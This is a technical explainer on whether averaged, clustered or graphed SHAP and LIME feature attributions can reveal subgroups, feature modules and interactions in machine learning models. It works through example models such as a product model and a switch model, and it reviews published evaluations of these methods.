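# Whether aggregated SHAP and LIME attributions reveal subgroups and interactions in a model

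## SHAP, LIME and the structure one might hope to find

Feature attribution explains a machine learning model's output by scoring how much each input contributed to it. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are two widely used attribution methods, particularly for tabular data. Both explain one prediction at a time. Analysts often average the scores across a whole dataset, cluster them or turn them into a graph, hoping to learn how the model works overall. What they can learn depends on what the scores measure and what kind of structure they are looking for.

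### Explaining one prediction

A trained model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a number $f(x)$. In a hospital, the features might be age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and the output might be an estimated risk. The function may be a sum of a thousand decision trees, and reading its parameters does little to explain why one patient scored high.

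*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gave several reasons for explaining single predictions. A doctor who sees that a "flu" prediction rests on sneezing and headache can check it against medical knowledge. An engineer can catch leakage, where something like a patient's ID number happens to correlate with the outcome in the training data and inflates the measured accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but the explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

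An attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to one prediction, according to a given method. The method matters because every attribution method makes assumptions, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Each one requires deciding what to compare the prediction with and what it means for a feature to be absent.

### SHAP values

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $S$ any subset of them, and let the value function $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave feature $i$ the score

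$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features already known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A SHAP value is therefore feature $i$'s contribution averaged over all orderings.

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so $v(S)$ needs a definition. It is commonly defined as the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values in $x$ and the others are copied from each sample in a reference set, called the background data. With no features known, this gives the average prediction over the background data, and with all of them known it gives $f(x)$, so the SHAP values of a sample add up to its prediction minus that average. The scores therefore depend on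 the background. If $f(x) = 3x_1$ and a sample has $x_1 = 1$, its SHAP value for $x_1$ is 3 against a background where $x_1$ has mean 0, and 0 against one where it has mean 1.

This is the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee started from a conditional version, which averages the model's output over samples that share $x$'s values on $S$, and treated the marginal one as a simplification for independent features. Sarpong and Commey stress that the two agree only under independence. Suppose that $f(x) = x_1$, that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and that both have mean zero. The marginal version gives $x_2$ nothing, because the model ignores it. The conditional version gives each feature $x_1/2$, because both carry the same information. When features are correlated, the marginal version runs the model on unrealistic combinations of values, as Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) point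 out in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*. The calculations that follow use the marginal version.

For a linear model with weights $w_j$, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \mathrm{E}[x_j])$, because revealing the feature changes the output by that amount regardless of which features were revealed before it.

### LIME coefficients

LIME replaces the model with a simpler one that is roughly right near the sample. It works in four steps:

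1. Generate many perturbed samples around $x$.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give each a weight that falls with its distance from $x$.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, usually with a penalty that keeps the fit simple.

LIME's coefficients are the weights of the fitted linear model. Their meaning depends on the linear model's input, which commonly takes one of two forms.

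In one form of LIME, the inputs are the raw feature values, and each coefficient is a slope that measures how fast the output rises with the feature near $x$. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied a version that draws its perturbed samples from a Gaussian distribution centred on $x$. They proved that, with enough samples, the coefficients equal the model's gradient averaged over that neighbourhood.

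The default software for tables does something else, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out in detail. It cuts the range of each feature into four bins at the quartiles. For each perturbed sample it picks a bin at random for every feature, then a value inside that bin. The linear model never receives these values. It receives $d$ indicators, each equal to 1 if the perturbed sample lies in the same bin as $x$ on that feature and 0 if it does not. A coefficient is then the effect of matching $x$ on one feature. When the distance weights are nearly flat, it comes to

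$$\beta_j = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\bigl(\mathrm{E}[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the same bin as } x_j] - \mathrm{E}[f]\bigr),$$

where the averages run over the perturbed samples. One consequence is that any two samples in the same bins on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

These definitions can give very different values, even for a linear model. For the earlier example $f(x) = 3x_1$, with $x_1$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope is 3 for every sample. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $3x_1$, which ranges from −3 to 3. The default LIME coefficient is always −3, −1, 1 or 3.

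### The attribution matrix

The attributions for $n$ samples form an attribution matrix, with one row per sample and one column per feature. Nearly every dataset-wide summary of SHAP or LIME processes this matrix in one of three ways.

Averaging each column of attributions gives one score per feature for the whole dataset. The usual score is the mean absolute attribution, which ignores sign. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) used it to measure global importance, and it is the bar length in the standard importance chart.

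Clustering the rows groups samples with similar explanations. Lundberg and colleagues called this "supervised clustering". Their reason for using it was that raw features come in different units, such as dollars, years and test scores, and any distance between samples has to weigh these units against each other, whereas all SHAP values are in the units of the model's output. Features that the model ignores also stop influencing the clusters. In medicine, clustering by explanation can separate patients who have the same predicted risk for different reasons. In *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning*, a study of delirium after surgery, Zheng, Allam and colleagues (2026) argue that such patients may need different interventions.

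Grouping the columns groups features instead of samples. Moradi (2025), in *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, measures the similarity of each pair of columns, draws a graph with features as nodes and similarities as links, and runs an algorithm that finds densely linked sets. The result depends on whether the attributions keep their signs. Two features that push the output in opposite directions count as opposed if signs are kept, but as similar if absolute values are used, because both attributions are large on the same samples.

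### Subgroups, modules and interactions

In the strict sense, a model has subgroups if the samples divide into a few groups and the model applies a different linear function to each. For example, the switch model outputs $x_1 + x_2$ when a fifth feature $s$ is negative and $x_3 + x_4$ when $s$ is positive. Applied work often uses a looser sense. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) looks for samples that received similar predictions for similar reasons. A single linear function can produce several such groups. Under $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, one sample can reach an output of 1 through $x_1$ and another through $x_2$.

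A feature module is a set of features whose attributions rise and fall together across samples. Because modules are defined from the attribution matrix, they depend on the model, the dataset and the attribution method.

An interaction is a part of the output that depends on several features jointly and that no sum of effects of fewer features can reproduce. A model without interactions is additive: $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. To test a pair of features, hold the others fixed, move the first from $a$ to $a'$ and the second from $b$ to $b'$, and compute

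$$f(a',b') - f(a',b) - f(a,b') + f(a,b).$$

If this is ever different from zero, the joint change differs from the sum of the separate changes, and the two features interact.

None of the three implies another. In the models below, each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The module column refers to SHAP values.

| Model | Features | Subgroups | Module | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
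| $\lvert x_1 \rvert + x_2$ | independent | yes: the weight of $x_1$ is −1 below zero and +1 above | no | no |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | nearly equal in every sample | no: one rule fits all samples | yes | no |
| $10x_1 + 10x_2 + x_1x_2$ | independent | no: the effect of $x_1$ changes gradually with $x_2$ | no: the correlation is below 0.001 | yes |

For the model in the top row, the SHAP value for $x_1$ is $\lvert x_1 \rvert - 1/2$, which is the same at −0.8 and at 0.8. The two samples fall under opposite rules, but no clustering of SHAP values will separate them, whereas LIME slopes would.

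The bottom row also changes if we drop the two large terms and keep only $x_1x_2$. SHAP then gives each feature half of the product, so the two columns are identical and form a perfect module. The LIME slopes are $x_2$ for the first feature and $x_1$ for the second, and those columns are independent, so they form no module.

### Where a cluster of attributions can come from

If an analyst clusters the rows and finds well-separated groups, those groups may simply be in the data. SHAP values of a linear model are rescaled copies of the features, so if $x_1$ falls into two clumps, its attributions do too, and a plot of the raw data would show the same groups.

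Clusters of SHAP values may also come from the model. Lin and Fukuyama drew simulated samples evenly from a ten-dimensional box, so the data had no clusters, and used a labelling rule with two routes to the same class. The two routes formed separate clusters of SHAP values. Such clusters still call for caution, because the form of the model also affects them. The SHAP values of a single decision tree clustered by leaf, the endpoint where the tree makes its prediction, and a tree has leaves whether or not the data contain real groups.

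The attribution method can create groups as well. With $f(x) = 3x_1$ and evenly spread data, default LIME sorts the samples into four tight clusters, one per bin, even though neither the data nor the model contains any division. Lin and Fukuyama warn that UMAP, a popular program for plotting many-dimensional data in two dimensions, is also known to produce false clusters when misused.

An obvious check is to vary one ingredient at a time and see whether the grouping stays the same. Because cluster labels are arbitrary, the comparison needs a score that ignores them. The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs of samples that both groupings put together or both keep apart, then rescales the count so that unrelated groupings score about 0. Only groupings identical up to relabelling score 1, as Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson explain in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*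 (2026). Adjusted mutual information applies the same kind of correction to the information that one grouping carries about the other. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) recommends the adjusted Rand index when the true groups are large and equal in size, and adjusted mutual information when they are unbalanced and some are small. *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes*, a study of women with migraine, used the adjusted Rand index to compare clusters of SHAP values with clusters of four raw variables. With simulated data, a better check is to compare the clusters with planted subgroups, which the experimenter built into the data.

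### The question and the short answer

Aggregated attributions, whether averaged, clustered or graphed, can reveal subgroups in a model under some conditions. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, clustering SHAP values recovered planted groups better than clustering the raw features. This can only work where the groups differ in their attributions, and a cluster in real data still has to be checked for other possible sources. Modules are defined as groups of columns, so grouping the columns finds them, but correlated features form modules even in a model that only adds them up. Aggregated attributions mostly cannot reveal interactions, because SHAP and LIME combine joint effects into scores for single features. If samples with the same value of a feature get different SHAP values for it, some interaction must be present, but measuring it and identifying the features involved generally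 requires a separate calculation on the model. Column averages are the least informative summary because they discard which sample had which score.

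## How a single attribution divides up an interaction

SHAP and LIME return one number per feature, so neither gives a separate number for an effect that two features produce jointly. SHAP splits that effect equally between the two features, and default LIME leaves most of it out. Each row of the attribution matrix has therefore lost information before anyone averages or clusters the rows.

### Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

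The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition is a standard way to separate main effects from interactions. It writes the output as a constant plus one term for every set of features. With three features,

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_{i} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + f_{123}(x_1, x_2, x_3).$$

Suppose the features are independent. The constant $f_\varnothing$ is the average output. The main effect $f_1$ is the average output when feature 1 keeps its value and the others vary, minus $f_\varnothing$. The pair term $f_{12}$ is the average output when features 1 and 2 both keep their values, minus $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_\varnothing$. Each larger term is likewise the average output when its features keep their values, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of those features. Each term then averages to zero if any one of its features varies while the others stay fixed.

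Now reveal the features one at a time, as in the definition of SHAP values. When the features in $S$ are known, the average output is

$$v(S) = \sum_{u \subseteq S} f_u(x_u),$$

because every term with a feature outside $S$ averages to zero. The term $f_{12}$ enters this sum when the second of its two features is revealed, and that feature gets credit for the whole term. Feature 1 comes later than feature 2 in half of all orderings, so after averaging each feature has half of $f_{12}$. In general, each member of a set $u$ arrives last in a fraction $1/|u|$ of the orderings. This gives the division formula:

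$$\phi_i = \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{f_u(x_u)}{|u|}.$$

With three features, $\phi_1 = f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f_{12} + f_{13}) + \tfrac{1}{3} f_{123}$. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) work through this case in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* and describe SHAP as an equal division of the functional ANOVA terms. They note that a formula of the same form holds for dependent features, but its terms are then no longer functional ANOVA effects. For correlated features, *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes synergistic interactions from redundant ones, where the features' contributions overlap, but SHAP divides both kinds equally among the features involved.

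If a model's interactions are weak, a single attribution has little interaction effect to divide up. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compared estimated main effects with SHAP explanations and found strong overall agreement across its datasets and model classes.

Strong interactions can make a SHAP value misleading. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ as an example. If the features are independent with mean zero, the main effect of $x_1$ is $x_1$ and the interaction is $2x_1x_2$, so

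$$\phi_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2 = x_1(1 + x_2).$$

At $x_2 = -1$, the attribution to $x_1$ is zero for every value of $x_1$, because the main effect of $x_1$ cancels its half of the interaction. SHAP therefore attributes the whole output, $-1 - x_1$, to $x_2$, even though the output falls by one whenever $x_1$ rises by one.

### The product model

The simplest model with only an interaction is the product model, $f = x_1x_2$, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average output is zero, and it stays zero when only one feature is known, so both main effects are zero. Each feature receives an attribution of $x_1x_2/2$.

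The SHAP values are $(½, ½)$ at both $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Yet the output rises with $x_1$ at the first sample, where $x_2 = 1$, and falls with $x_1$ at the second, where $x_2 = -1$.

At both samples, the output is 1 and the two features are interchangeable. Any method, not just the Shapley formula, must therefore give each feature ½ if its scores add up to the output and it treats interchangeable features alike.

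LIME on match indicators has the same problem. Let $z_j$ be the indicator for feature $j$. At $(1, 1)$, a match means the feature equals +1, so the output for a perturbed sample is $(2z_1 - 1)(2z_2 - 1)$. At $(-1, -1)$, a match means the feature equals −1, but the two minus signs cancel and the output is the same expression. LIME therefore fits its linear model to the same data with the same weights at both samples, and its scores are identical.

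Those scores can also be zero. If each mismatch multiplies a perturbed sample's weight by $a$, both coefficients are $2(1-a)/(1+a)$, which is zero when all samples have equal weight ($a = 1$).

LIME slopes do separate the samples when the features can take any real value and the kernel is narrow, meaning the weights fall off quickly with distance from $x$. For $f = x_1x_2$, the coefficients are then close to the gradient, $(x_2, x_1)$. Match indicators break this connection. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) observes that cutting features into bins loses the obvious link between LIME and the gradient.

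| Sample | Output | SHAP values | LIME on match indicators, $a = ½$ | LIME slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅔ | 1, 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅔ | −1, −1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −½, −½ | −⅔, −⅔ | −1, 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −½, −½ | −⅔, −⅔ | 1, −1 |

No single row of this table proves that the model contains an interaction. At $(1, 1)$, the additive model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ has the same output and SHAP values, and the additive model $x_1 + x_2$ has the same slopes.

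Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied this ambiguity in general in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They take the models in a given class that make the observed prediction at $x$, then keep only those that also share the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex than the first. By this definition, a SHAP explanation of one sample is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general.

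Their result applies to a single explanation, and explanations of several rows together can rule out more models. For instance, at $(1, -1)$ the additive model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ has SHAP values $(½, -½)$, which the product model never produces.

### The switch model

Suppose the five features in the switch model are independent standard normal variables. For a sample with positive $s$, the model outputs $x_3 + x_4$. It uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ only when $s$ is negative.

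Averaged over $s$, each of the other four features counts half the time, so its main effect is half its value. The interaction with $s$ adds the missing half for $x_3$ and $x_4$ and removes the half already counted for $x_1$ and $x_2$. SHAP assigns half of each correction to $s$.

| Feature | Main effect | Interaction with $s$ | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (unused) | $x_1/2$ | $-x_1/2$ | $x_1/4$ |
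| $x_2$ (unused) | $x_2/2$ | $-x_2/2$ | $x_2/4$ |
| $x_3$ (used) | $x_3/2$ | $x_3/2$ | $3x_3/4$ |
| $x_4$ (used) | $x_4/2$ | $x_4/2$ | $3x_4/4$ |
| $s$ | 0 | | $(x_3 + x_4 - x_1 - x_2)/4$ |

The SHAP values add up to $x_3 + x_4$ because the average output is zero. But each of the two features that the model ignored still gets a SHAP value equal to a quarter of the feature's own value. If $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 0$, $x_3 = 0.5$ and $x_4 = 0.1$, the output is 0.6, and the SHAP values are 0.5, 0, 0.375 and 0.075 for $x_1$ to $x_4$ and −0.35 for $s$. The largest is for $x_1$, which the model did not use for this input. The unused $x_1$ outranks $x_3$ whenever it is more than three times as large in absolute value, which happens in about 20% of samples.

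The leak is worse for small groups, because an unused feature is attributed half its value times the share of the population in the other group. If only a tenth of the population has positive $s$, the unused features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each attributed 45% of their value in those samples, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ are attributed only 55% of theirs. In the other nine tenths, the unused features $x_3$ and $x_4$ are attributed 5%, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are attributed 95%.

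Default LIME can do even worse when its weights are nearly flat. In that case, the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derived compares the average output when feature $j$ lies in the sample's bin with the overall average. The other features vary freely in both averages, so the difference is the main effect of feature $j$, averaged over the bin, and excludes interactions. In the switch model, LIME then scores all four features by the same rule whatever the value of $s$ and gives $s$ itself a score of zero, so the explanation doesn't show the switch at all. By contrast, LIME with a narrow kernel gives the correct slopes except near $s = 0$, namely 1 for $x_3$ and $x_4$ and 0 for the rest.

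Recovering the undivided interaction would help, but its sign can have more than one cause. When $s$ and $x_1$ are both positive, their interaction is negative because $s$ has switched $x_1$ off. Two features that substitute for each other also produce a negative interaction. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that users cannot distinguish these two cases from the usual interaction scores.

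### A theorem for piecewise linear models

The switch model belongs to a broad family. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, studied models that divide the input space into boxes and apply a different linear function in each. Box $k$ allows feature $i$ the range $A_{i,k}$, and inside the box the output is $f_k(x) = \sum_i a_{i,k}x_i + b_k$. For independent features, they proved that the SHAP value of feature $l$ is a sum over all the boxes, including those that do not contain the sample:

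$$\phi_l = \sum_k \left[\left(\frac{I_{l,k}}{p_{l,k}} - 1\right)\sum_S w(S)\,v_k(S) \;+\; a_{l,k}\,(x_l - m_{l,k})\sum_S w(S)\,r_k(S)\right].$$

Here $S$ runs over the sets of other features, and $w(S)$ is the usual Shapley weight. The indicator $I_{l,k}$ is 1 if $x_l$ lies in the range $A_{l,k}$ and 0 if not, $p_{l,k}$ is the share of the population in that range, and $m_{l,k}$ is the feature's mean there. $v_k(S)$ is box $k$'s contribution to the average output when the features in $S$ are known. $r_k(S)$ is the probability of landing in box $k$ when feature $l$ and the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the others are random.

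The proof handles one box at a time. The model is a sum of pieces, each equal to $f_k$ inside box $k$ and zero outside, and the SHAP values of a sum are the sums of its pieces' SHAP values. Revealing feature $l$ changes the average of a piece in two ways. It makes box $k$ more likely if $x_l$ lies in the box's range, and impossible otherwise, which gives the first part of the formula. It also replaces the feature's mean with its actual value in the linear function, which gives the second part.

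The formula becomes much simpler for a feature that sets no box boundary, such as $x_1$ in the switch model. The first part vanishes, leaving

$$\phi_l = (x_l - \mathrm{E}[X_l])\sum_k a_{l,k}\,\rho_k, \qquad \rho_k = \sum_S w(S)\,r_k(S).$$

Because the weights $\rho_k$ add up to 1, the SHAP value is the feature's distance from its mean times a weighted average of its coefficients in all the boxes. In the switch model, the weights are ¾ for the sample's own box and ¼ for the other.

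Amoukou and Brunel conclude that SHAP can credit a feature that is irrelevant both locally and globally. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because "globally irrelevant" in the theorem means only that the feature sets no box boundary. In the switch model, $x_1$ is globally irrelevant in this sense, although it affects half of all predictions. If a feature sets no boundary and has a zero coefficient in every box, the formula gives it an attribution of exactly zero.

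They also tested the switch model with features spread evenly between −1 and 1 and one extra feature that the model did not use. They ranked the features other than the switch by the size of their attributions and checked whether the two used features came first. The used features filled only 41% of the top two places under SHAP and 53% under LIME. The LIME figure fits the calculation above, since a method that scores all four features by the same rule should get about half right. The SHAP figure is harder to explain, because the model's exact SHAP values would put used features in about 80% of the top places. The equal division therefore cannot explain most of the reported errors.

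### LIME and the choice of kernel width

Amoukou and Brunel also argue against LIME. They applied it to samples on one side of the switch, in a version of the switch model where only $x_2$ and $x_4$ had nonzero coefficients (2 and 5). LIME gave nonzero scores to $x_1$ and $x_3$, which they present as the same fault they found in SHAP.

Sampling error is the more likely cause of these scores. The model doesn't use these two features on either side, so the scores can't come from another region. With enough independently perturbed samples, both coefficients should approach zero.

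Their evidence on kernel width is stronger. They trained a random forest on a German credit dataset with 1,000 people and 20 features, then computed LIME coefficients with the kernel width set to the median distance between samples, a common rule of thumb, and again with half that width. Halving the width reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. A narrow kernel brings slopes closer to the model's behaviour at $x$, as in the product and switch models, but nobody knows the true slopes on real data, so there is no obvious way to tell which width is right.

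### Keeping the explanation local

The theorem implies that changing a model far from a sample can change the sample's SHAP values. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *VARSHAP* with three simulated groups of patients, which all initially followed the rule $Y = X_1 + 0.2X_2$. They then changed the rule for one group to $Y = X_1 - 0.05X_1X_2$ and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of a different group, where the model had stayed the same. The SHAP value of $X_2$ went from positive to negative, while LIME's scores were more stable. The results were similar when they replaced the trained neural networks with the exact formulas, so imperfect training did not cause them.

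The paper's alternative, also called VARSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but changes the quantity it divides among the features. It perturbs the sample slightly, measures the variance of the output, and credits each feature with the reduction in variance when that feature is held fixed. Because the perturbations are small, the model's behavior far from the sample has little influence on the attributions. In a benchmark that used several evaluation measures, the best versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, compared with 3.74 for SHAP with background data and 5.51 or worse for LIME.

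VARSHAP would still fail to separate the two samples of the product model. If both features are perturbed with variance $\sigma^2$, the score of $x_1$ has size $\sigma^2x_2^2 + \sigma^4/2$. Because $x_2$ is squared, the score is the same at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$.

### The case for spreading the credit

Arguably, SHAP is working as intended. It is meant to measure how the sample's values moved the prediction away from the population average, not to identify which formula the model applied.

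In the earlier sample, $x_1 = 2$ and $s$ is positive. If $s$ is unknown, learning that $x_1 = 2$ raises the expected output by 1, because the model scores half the population on $x_1$, but if $s$ is already known to be positive, the expected output doesn't change. SHAP averages the two cases and gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5, which is reasonable for a question about the whole population.

An analyst who wants a different comparison can change the background. If the background contains only samples with positive $s$, then $x_3$ and $x_4$ get their full values, and $x_1$, $x_2$ and $s$ get zero. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) gives an example in which the true slope of a feature is 3 in one region and −3 in another. Against the full background, SHAP values show slopes of 1.5 and −1.5, because the other half of the effect goes to the feature that defines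 the regions. Recomputing the SHAP values within each region brings the slopes close to 3 and −3.

Herren and colleagues report that Chen and others made a similar defence in 2020, arguing that the Shapley approach is sound and that users must work out which version suits their problem. This advice works well when the analyst already knows the relevant groups, but it is less helpful for discovering unknown subgroups from the attributions, because choosing the right background would require knowing the subgroups in advance.

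### Tests on models with known interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer ran an early large test of these methods in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), with a later version in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?* (2023). They tested SHAP, LIME and three other methods on 2,000 randomly generated formulas, each a sum of terms, some of which combined several features. Because they knew every term, they could calculate its true contribution to each output. They drew the features independently and uniformly between −1 and 1.

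Errors grew for every method as the formulas gained more features, more interactions or more features per interaction. SHAP did best. LIME could explain only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. The larger formulas LIME could explain were the simpler ones, which is the only reason it seemed to improve as the number of features rose.

SHAP's errors in this test must have come from estimation, not from the equal division. When a formula contained a joint term in $x_1$ and $x_2$, Carmichael and Scheirer added the two attributions before comparing them with the truth. Dividing a term does not change the total, so exact SHAP values would have had no error. The researchers instead used Kernel SHAP, which saves time by evaluating only some of the possible feature sets. Herren and colleagues show, in an example with six features, that this shortcut divides pair interactions correctly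 after very few evaluations. That result does not extend to interactions among three or more features, which fits the finding that errors grew with the size of the interactions.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests how attributions divide up an interaction. It is a collection of small neural networks, each built by hand to show one kind of behaviour. In the network for interactions, the weight of each continuous feature depends on whether a paired categorical feature is 0 or 1. For example, a person's salary might count differently towards a credit score depending on whether the person is old or young.

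The measure was the mean squared difference from the expected attributions, so lower is better. "Trained" refers to ordinary networks that learned the same behaviour from data.

| Method | Hand-built networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.099 | 0.104 |
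| Kernel SHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 |

Gradient-based methods scored perfectly on the hand-built networks, while the Shapley methods and LIME did not, partly because of what the test counts as correct. Multiplying a continuous feature by its gradient gives the feature's current weight times its value, so a perfect score means that the expected attributions assign the whole effect to the continuous feature. SHAP assigns part of the effect to the categorical feature that selected the weight, which counts as an error.

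The advantage of the gradient methods mostly disappeared on the trained networks, where Shapley value sampling had the lowest average error of the methods in the table. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations nearly as large as the averages. In another test, where categorical features cancelled the effect of continuous ones, Shapley value sampling had a lower error than the gradient methods on the hand-built networks (0.055 against 0.175). A cancelled feature has a gradient of zero, so the gradient methods assigned no attribution to either feature. Shapley value sampling also evaluates the model with the cancelling feature removed, so it can detect the effect that was cancelled.

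## What averaging over the dataset keeps and loses

The usual importance chart reduces each column of the attribution matrix to one number. For a dataset with 10,000 samples and 20 features, it reduces 200,000 attributions to 20 bars. Each bar summarizes only one column, so the chart doesn't show which attributions occurred together in the same sample. Other column summaries, such as the range or the variance, preserve different information about each column but don't show this either.

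### Signed means

A column of SHAP values, with signs kept, always averages to zero if the samples being explained are also the background data. For independent features, this is because SHAP splits each functional ANOVA term equally among the features in it, as Herren and colleagues describe. Each SHAP value is therefore a sum of fractions of these terms, and every term averages to zero.

The features need not be independent. Let $g(S)$ be the average of $v(S)$ over the dataset. This is the model's average output when the features in $S$ come from one random sample and all other features come from a second. Both samples come from the same data, so swapping them doesn't change the average, and $g(S) = g(N \setminus S)$. Adding feature $i$ to $S$ changes the average output by $g(S \cup \{i\}) - g(S)$. Adding it to the features outside $S \cup \{i\}$ changes the average output by $g(S) - g(S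 \cup \{i\})$, which is exactly the opposite. The Shapley formula gives both changes the same weight, so they cancel.

A nonzero mean of a feature's signed SHAP values shows only that the explained samples differ from the background. In a linear model, this mean equals the feature's weight times the difference between its average in the explained samples and its average in the background. Software that uses a small random sample as the background will produce nonzero means for this reason alone.

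### Mean absolute values

Ignoring the signs of attributions keeps positive and negative values from cancelling in the average. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes the mean absolute attribution and the mean squared attribution as the two most common global summaries of SHAP, and develops the first confidence intervals for both. The intervals show how precisely the data determine the length of a bar in a plot of these summaries, but even a precisely estimated bar can hide the model's structure.

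In the switch model, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1/4$ in half the samples and $3x_1/4$ in the other half. A standard normal variable has an average absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$, so the mean absolute attribution is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\right) \times 0.798 = 0.399.$$

The same calculation applies to $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. The SHAP value of $s$ is the sum of four independent standard normal variables, each with a plus or minus sign, divided by 4, so it is normal with standard deviation ½. Its mean absolute value is also $½ \times 0.798 = 0.399$.

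All five bars are therefore equally long. The additive model $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + s)/2$ has the same chart, because each of its SHAP values is half of a standard normal variable. The chart doesn't show that $s$ selects which features the model uses, or even that the model has a switch.

The bars also look the same for the product model and the additive model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. The product model's SHAP values are always ½ or −½, so the mean absolute value is 0.5 for both features, as it is in the additive model.

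When features are independent, any bar chart could have come from a linear model in which each feature's weight is its bar length divided by the feature's average distance from its mean. A linear model has no subgroups or interactions, so the usual bar chart cannot in general reveal either.

Small subgroups are particularly easy to miss, because the chart cannot distinguish a feature that matters a lot to a few people from one that matters slightly to everyone. If only a tenth of the population has positive $s$, the bar for $x_3$ falls to 0.08, while the bar for $x_1$ rises to 0.72. A linear model that gave $x_3$ a weight of 0.1 for everyone would produce the same bar for $x_3$.

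If features are dependent, a feature can have an aggregate SHAP value of zero and still affect the model's output. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model on data that lie on a ring. One feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring, yet the model's output there clearly depends on that feature. This happens because SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, where the paper sets the outputs to cancel the feature's effect.

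Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. This makes the features independent, and they proved that a feature whose SHAP values are then zero everywhere has no effect on the output. They also proved a version for features whose average SHAP values are small but nonzero, and another for Kernel SHAP that holds even when it approximates the true SHAP values poorly. But the shuffled data contain combinations of values that may never occur in practice, so a large average could reflect behavior that no real sample would trigger.

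### Variances, ranges and quantiles

Other statistics can separate the two five-feature models from each other. The table compares them when half the population has positive $s$.

| Summary of the SHAP values | Switch model, $x_1$ to $x_4$ | Switch model, $s$ | Additive model, every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Variance | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
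| 95th percentile | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 95th minus 5th percentile | 1.92 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

The attributions of the first four features have a larger variance in the switch model because they mix small values with large ones. The full range, from lowest to highest, has no fixed value in either model because normal variables are unbounded. In a real dataset, the range would depend on the most extreme samples and tend to grow with the size of the dataset.

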